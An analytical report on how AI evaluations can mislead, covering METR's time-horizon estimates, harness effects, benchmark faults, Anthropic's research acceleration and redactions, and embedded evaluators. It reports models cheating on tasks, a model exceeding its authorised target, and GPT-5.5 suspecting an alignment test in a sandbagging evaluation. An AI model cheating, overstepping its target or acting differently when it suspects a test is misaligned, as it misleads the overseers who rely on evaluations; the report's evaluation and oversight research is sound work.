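Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. Three succeed without cheating, three fail without cheating and four involve cheating. The model's success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. The effect on the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is much larger, because a higher success rate on the longest tasks pushes that length beyond the longest task in the data.

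In March, no task in METR's suite was longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five of 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more. A 270-hour horizon is therefore an extrapolation to nine times the length of the longest task. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. Treating cheats as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do, and the result lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding cheats left no data for several informative long tasks. It could also overstate Sol's ability if Sol cheated mostly where an honest attempt would have failed. METR's standard method, which counts cheats as failures, could understate Sol's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. It also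 relies on reviewers to catch the cheating, because any cheat they miss counts as a success.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but nobody could recompute it from METR's runs.

Sol was an extreme case of a problem METR had already encountered. OpenAI's May guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), reports that GPT-5.4's horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about six after human reviewers removed successes achieved by cheating. METR's next update on research-related skills, published in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of its title states that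 these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR also believes that an evaluator's prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, with cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. One of its researchers said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating. Two teams using the same model and scoring rule could therefore get different horizons if one added a sentence to the prompt.

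### When the harness or the tasks make the difference

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published on the same day two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older parts of a long conversation.

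The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

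OpenAI's guidance recommends a shared harness for comparing models and the strongest realistic harness for finding out what a model can do. News reports confused the two uses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the one reported.

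Faulty tasks can also make scores wrong. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro measure how well models repair real software, using automatic tests to check each repair. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found many faulty tasks. Its May guidance lists common faults in benchmarks generally, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous instructions, missing files and tests that require details the task never mentioned. These faults lower a model's score, but others raise it, such as a stored project history that still contains the correct repair.

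Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are flawed and reject every correct solution. A model that solves 75 of the 80 sound tasks scores 75%, even though it solved 94% of them. If a later model scores 90%, it must have passed at least ten of the flawed tasks, possibly by memorising the expected answers. A very high score on this benchmark is therefore suspect, and rerunning the test would only produce the same score.

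When METR introduced a new version of its suite in January 2026, it also had to change or remove tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored (METR, 2026). It more than doubled the number of long tasks, moved to different testing software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

### What another team needs for a rerun

A single unrecorded setting can spoil a comparison. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in 0%. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's sentence whether Astra also ran without safeguards, so they cannot judge how much of the improvement came from the model.

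Two published schemes set out what evaluators should report. OpenAI's guidance concentrates on the technical set-up and on checks for cheating, refusals and similar distortions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of an evaluation's context, covering who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The table compares the guidance and the main text of *Audit Cards* with what someone would need to rerun an evaluation.

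| Fix and record | Why it matters | OpenAI | Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and reasoning effort | Astra scored 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on effort | Model and reasoning setting, but no identifier for the exact saved copy | What was tested, and which later changes make the result obsolete |
| System prompt | Can change how often a model cheats | Only as part of the harness | Not named |
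| Harness version | Moved Astra from 62.7% to 98.6% | Yes, with any changes between evaluations | Whether the test covers the model alone or its harness too |
| Tool access | With code execution, Astra wrote its own puzzle-solving programs | Yes | Not named |
| Token budget | Ten times the budget raised results on a UK government cyber test by up to 59% | Yes, with time and cost | Computing power and time |
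| Number of attempts | Counting the best of ten tries raises a score | Yes | Not named |
| Grader | Any cheat it misses counts as a success | Scoring method, for comparisons | How to interpret the scores |
| Excluded runs | Moved Sol from 11.3 to 71 hours | Yes, with the reasons and the effect on the result | Only under general limitations |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like inability | Yes | Yes |

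OpenAI's guidance covers more of the list, partly because Staufer and colleagues leave the technical details to specialised guides for each kind of test. But it does not call for a margin of error or disclosure of who paid the evaluators. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, so it is little help with the subversion tests that a safety dashboard would need. Both schemes cover only what evaluators write down, so neither requires a developer to keep the old checkpoint available for a rerun.

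Evaluators have often reported little of this context. Staufer and colleagues graded how fully 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 covered each topic, on a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 1.15 for the test procedure, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how auditors were chosen and paid. Those reports are now old, and METR disclosed more in its post on Sol than most of them did. METR listed what OpenAI provided and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

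### How much of a difference is luck

Even with every setting fixed, a score from a small number of tasks is uncertain. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured success rate and the rate the model would achieve over an endless supply of similar tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If one model solves 12 of 40 tasks (30%) and another solves 16 (40%), the standard errors are √(0.3 × 0.7/40), about 7.2 points, and √(0.4 × 0.6/40), about 7.7 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 10.6 points, which is larger than the 10-point gap itself. The 95% interval runs from roughly 11 points in favour of the first model to 31 in favour of the second, so these results cannot show which is better. At the same rates, each model would need about 173 tasks before the interval excluded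 zero.

When both models attempt the same tasks, the comparison can be somewhat more precise, because a hard task is usually hard for both. METR (2026) notes that the uncertainty in comparing two models is a bit smaller than the uncertainty in either model's horizon, which has historically been a factor of about two in each direction. In the example, the clearest possible result would be that the second model solved all 12 tasks the first model solved, plus four more. Their results would then differ on four tasks, all in the second model's favour. If the models were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same model one time in eight by chance.

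Evaluators cannot solve this problem by running the same 40 tasks many times. If a model always solves one task and always fails another, repeating either adds no information. METR found a similar pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

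Suppose a model shows that pattern on 40 tasks, with a 50% chance on each mixed one, and attempts every task six times. Treating the 240 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The correct figure is about 6.7 points, because the attempts are only as informative as 55 separate tasks. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to about 6.5 points, so getting it much lower requires more tasks.

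Repeated attempts can also help check a published score. If another team reruns the same 40 tasks six times each, the choice of tasks no longer varies, and chance differences between attempts contribute a standard error of only about 1.9 points. A developer who promises that others can recompute its score should therefore state both a narrow margin within which their results should match and a wide margin for buyers who want to know how far the score applies to similar work.

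METR calculates its intervals by building many artificial datasets. For each one, it draws at random from the families of similar tasks, then from the tasks within each family, then from the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. If it resampled only the attempts, the intervals would be much too narrow.

### Reproducible and still wrong

These intervals describe uncertainty about tasks like the ones in the test, and real work may be quite different. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that most jobs are messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to argue that horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that models can manage in practice. If he is right, METR's horizons could mislead a research manager who used them to plan a project,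 even if another team had reproduced every one exactly.

A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI's guidance describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Another laboratory with the same checkpoint and questions could therefore reproduce the near-perfect score without learning how GPT-5.5 would behave if it did not suspect a test.

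## Anthropic's figures on research speed and METR's check of them

Besides benchmark scores for individual models, Anthropic publishes figures on how fast it is improving its models. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at the company examining the evidence behind these figures and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence from the public version of METR's report.

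### Why research speed is a safety figure

If two years of progress takes only one, dangerous abilities arrive sooner, and the people who build monitors and safeguards have half as long to prepare. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, made a similar point in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The speedup could also compound, because faster research yields better models, which may speed up research again.

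Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for when AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Crossing it triggers further duties for the company. In practice, Anthropic has assessed this in its reports by asking whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that doing so requires direct evidence from inside the developers.

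### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, a grade Anthropic calls AL4. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models assigned the grades.

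A Claude model that grades Claude's contribution may be too generous, but the February figure is some evidence against this. If the rater often mistook human-led work for Claude-led work, it should have made the same mistake in February and reported more than 1%. This reasoning holds only if Anthropic used the same rater and criteria in both months. It also weakens as staff use Claude more, because a project in which Claude wrote most of the text but a person made the decisions is easier to misjudge than one Claude barely touched. It would be a better check if people outside the company graded a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic published how often their grades matched the model's.

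The choice of sample matters as much as the rater. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's report on its own research, gives agents' success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A sample split evenly between the two tasks would give an overall rate of 52%, while one with four-fifths monitoring would give 68% without any improvement in the agents.

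OpenAI's headline figures are success rates on tasks of a given length, while Anthropic's index measures a share of all research work. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's to determine which company has automated more.

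The index also does not measure speed. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else proceeded as before, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the speed, Claude would also have to help with much of the work that people still lead.

Five days after announcing the 26% figure, Anthropic reported in its 22 September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic's two publications are compatible, but the card's test is demanding, because Anthropic could double its pace for a few months, or double it partly by hiring, without meeting it.

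### Just under a factor of two

METR (2026) had already reviewed, in May, a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion, largely because of evidence that emerged after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

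*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

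The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it didn't show how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A published margin of error would have shown the public this possibility in August.

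### How METR estimated the pace

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. McCandlish describes the assessment as separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators.

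METR's summary of what it saw, quoted at length in thezvi, covers:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and grading criteria
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and RL
- computing power used for training, by area
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them
- lines of code, and spending on AI agents over time

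Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. Their help probably made the assessment better informed, but it also means that METR relied partly on the company it was assessing to find and prepare the evidence.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast AECI rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, and estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

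The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had figures for three unreleased internal models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz reports that including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. He thinks that someone looking only at public models could still see a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos.

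An invented example shows how a late point can do this. Suppose a company gained 10 points a year before October 2025, and six months later its best public model scores 8.5 points higher. That is 17 points a year, or 1.7 times the old rate. If an unreleased model scores 19 points above the October 2025 level after a full year, the rate for that year is 1.9 times the old one. An outsider who could test only the public model could not calculate the second figure.

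The earlier rate matters just as much because it is the denominator. If the company had gained 13.6 points a year before October 2025, its 19 points would be an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

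| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of AECI for Anthropic's models since October 2025, against the earlier rate |
| 1.4 | The same comparison with all developers' models included |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates under alternative choices of analysis |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026, against March 2024 to October 2025 |

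The 95% interval in the first row covers statistical uncertainty under one method, and the third row shows how much the result depends on the method. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The last row is a judgement that also draws on interviews and internal data, so readers cannot derive it from the index. Most METR staff on the project shared that judgement, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within the team.

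The conclusion applies only to "well-specified tasks", which are tasks a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR warned that progress on messier work may have been slower. The conclusion could also be wrong in the other direction, because an index of general ability could miss a model that is unusually good at research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

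### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It reached this estimate partly by elimination. More computing power is the usual reason models improve, but METR was confident that Anthropic had not started scaling up its training compute faster than before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

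Staff accounts were consistent with this but are much harder to quantify. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR had warned in its May review that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

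Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by less. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all of the work would take about half the original time (0.45 + 0.55/12). Much of the unchanged 45% could easily be time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The two figures can therefore both be right, though the polls are too informal to confirm the estimate from the index.

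METR learned that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and it understood that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. It saw signs that this might soon change. It also found no convincing evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR considered this finding tentative because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

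The finding of acceleration is somewhat more credible because METR's staff thought a marked speed-up would be surprising. They reasoned that research tends to yield diminishing returns and has depended on ever more computing power.

### The dispute over the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. The public version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

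McCandlish defended the redactions, though he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He argued that an account of what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but described it as a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

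His argument is persuasive for details of method. If a new training technique explains part of the acceleration, describing it could help every competitor. The argument is less persuasive for totals, such as a growth rate, from which a competitor could learn that progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Readers cannot judge how much of the missing evidence falls into either group, because METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

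The result does poorly on reproducibility. A reader can follow METR's reasoning about AECI, but cannot run the benchmarks on Models 2, 3 and 4 or examine the efficiency data behind the overall judgement. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. This reliance matters more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure about them. Another team might have reached a different figure, such as 1.4, from the same files.

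If the full report stays unpublished, a second team could examine it and its data under the same confidentiality terms, and publish only whether it reached a similar figure. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful option, the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either would let someone check METR's reading without giving competitors the roadmap.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

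Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the report and Anthropic's policy, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been passed. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether he agreed with her. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including an assessment of the company's position under the policy.

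In its September system card, Anthropic tested for a twofold acceleration attributable to AI, so the answer depends on AI's share of the extra speed as well as the overall pace. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which falls short of the test. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate to meet it, and METR's range extends well beyond that. The duties that follow from the policy could therefore depend on the 80% figure, which METR offers as a guess.

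Anthropic's IPO in November complicates any new disclosure. According to Mowshowitz, the company is in a quiet period until 14 December, and publishing a number it left out of its prospectus could create legal liability. He made this point about data on pretraining, which OpenAI had just published and he wanted Anthropic to publish too.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model remains, after pretraining, about the next token, a word or fragment of a word. A model that narrows each choice to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. Developers usually report its logarithm, which is the average over *N* tokens of the negative log of the probability *p* that the model gave each correct token:

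log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. Lower values are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. OpenAI sees a steep acceleration in 2026 and expects further "transformative capabilities" at values of around 0.68 to 0.7.

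Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and to exceed them only as they get better at understanding how AI behaves. He acknowledged that competitors can tell from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. His decision to disclose them weakens the case for redacting similar figures at Anthropic, but it does not prove that such figures are harmless or justify revealing the methods behind them.

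A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far more capable model through RL. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

Comparisons between models also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model's log-perplexity is 0.8 and the second's is 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested a measure of this kind for future comparisons. OpenAI changed tokenizers between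 GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published trend may not account for the change.

OpenAI also admits that the set of text it keeps out of training for this test is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but neither can settle the question by testing the models on a larger set.

Microsoft came closest to an outside use of the test. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a second company can apply the method, but Microsoft did not recompute any of OpenAI's figures. Anyone can fit a new line through the points OpenAI published, but recomputing those points would require the base models, including the unreleased ones, and the held-out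 text. OpenAI could not publish that text without spoiling the test, so a trusted outside team would have to run the models under confidentiality.

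## Outside evaluators at work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October that a six-person team from METR had started work there, separately from METR's study of research speed. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on narrower terms.

### The September pledges

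On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in widening access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Critics have since held him to the phrase "employee-like access".

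In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research wrote that it understood the companies' commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. That suggests testing the pledges by checking whether an evaluator can open the same files, run the same code and question the same colleagues as an employee studying the same risk.

Apollo had explained why this matters a day earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such tests miss earlier internal use, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it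 wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

The outside investigation of that attack is a useful baseline. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

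### The terms side by side

Anthropic's terms come mainly from its own announcement, which both Clubic and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarise. For OpenAI, the fullest single account is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies model behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo. A dash marks a point these accounts leave open.

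| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six staff | Six staff | – | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Researchers who study model internals |
| How long | – | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Models | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can reach | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest RL run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Internal models in training |
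| Code | Internal systems; architecture case by case | Relevant code | – | Transluce can bring some of its own tools | – |
| Training data | Customer data excluded | Relevant datasets | The model's attempts during the run | Transcripts from earlier training runs | – |
| Logs and records | Roughly what the risk teams can reach | Rewards, interventions in training, flagged behaviour | Misalignment monitoring records for the run | Evaluation transcripts, safety-case documents | – |
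| Whom they may talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with a colleague | Employees on an approved list; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Who sets the questions | METR, for its risk assessments | Apollo tests four agreed claims | METR, within the selected run | Agreed scope: OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreed scope: monitoring and debugging training |
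| Who can redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| What the public gets | METR's assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | – | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work proceeds |

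METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to Amodei's pledge. The team has company hardware and office space, and binding agreements bar it from sharing its work with METR colleagues on other projects, even those who also work with Anthropic. The team cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, which should matter little for most questions about a model's behaviour. Not having architectural details could matter more, because a design change might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and monitors could not read that reasoning. Anthropic fears that evaluators who also work for competitors might leak these details, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

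Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their examiners.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks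 with Hugging Face.

METR did not immediately comment on the terms. The day before the announcement, it had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about limits and redactions. CNA cites a Reuters report from the same week that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

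### OpenAI's narrower terms

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This carries more weight than an outside critic's view, since Transluce knows the terms and hopes to return for a larger assessment. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and OpenAI's choice of partners, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September agreement in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

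In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' access as very narrow. She said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

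These restrictions limit what evaluators can discover. Suppose one engineer knows that a monitor was switched off during a project. An assessor with a list of approved contacts may never meet that engineer, or know to ask for them. Slack messages could also reveal the gap, and messages written at the time are harder to tailor to an audit than interview answers. Similarly, METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest RL run, but in the first phase it cannot investigate failures outside that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

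OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is partly right, because the industry has no settled standard, but OpenAI had drafts to work from. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and both Apollo and METR had published proposals by mid-October. Anthropic had also announced broader terms a month before OpenAI announced its own. The promise of deeper access will be easier to judge in early 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a more complete assessment, though they have not finalised its details.

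### Reporting what nobody could check

According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or would put security or intellectual property at risk, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

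This right keeps readers from overestimating a finding, though it does not make the finding stronger. Suppose an evaluator finds no subversion in the logs of 600,000 internal sessions, and the company withholds another 400,000 on security grounds. If the evaluator could not mention the gap, readers would assume the result covered the whole company. Disclosing it lets them know that 40% of the sessions were not examined and that the company chose which ones.

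Transluce has a more detailed version of the same right. It will publish what extra access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how those refusals affected its conclusions. At Anthropic, METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Both rights put some pressure on a company that withholds too much.

Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, so its public report could not include, for example, a finding that an unreleased model deceived its users far more often than the released ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see such a finding because it receives the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

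Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A company's attestation adds more when the statement it confirms goes against the company's interest. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the server records, the finding is strong and needs no attestation. If OpenAI confirms the engineer's account, that is also strong evidence, because the admission is against the company's interest. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, readers learn only that the question remains open. If the engineer had instead said that the monitor was never off, and OpenAI confirmed that, the report would contain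 little more than the company's own assurance, which deserves about as much weight as a press release.

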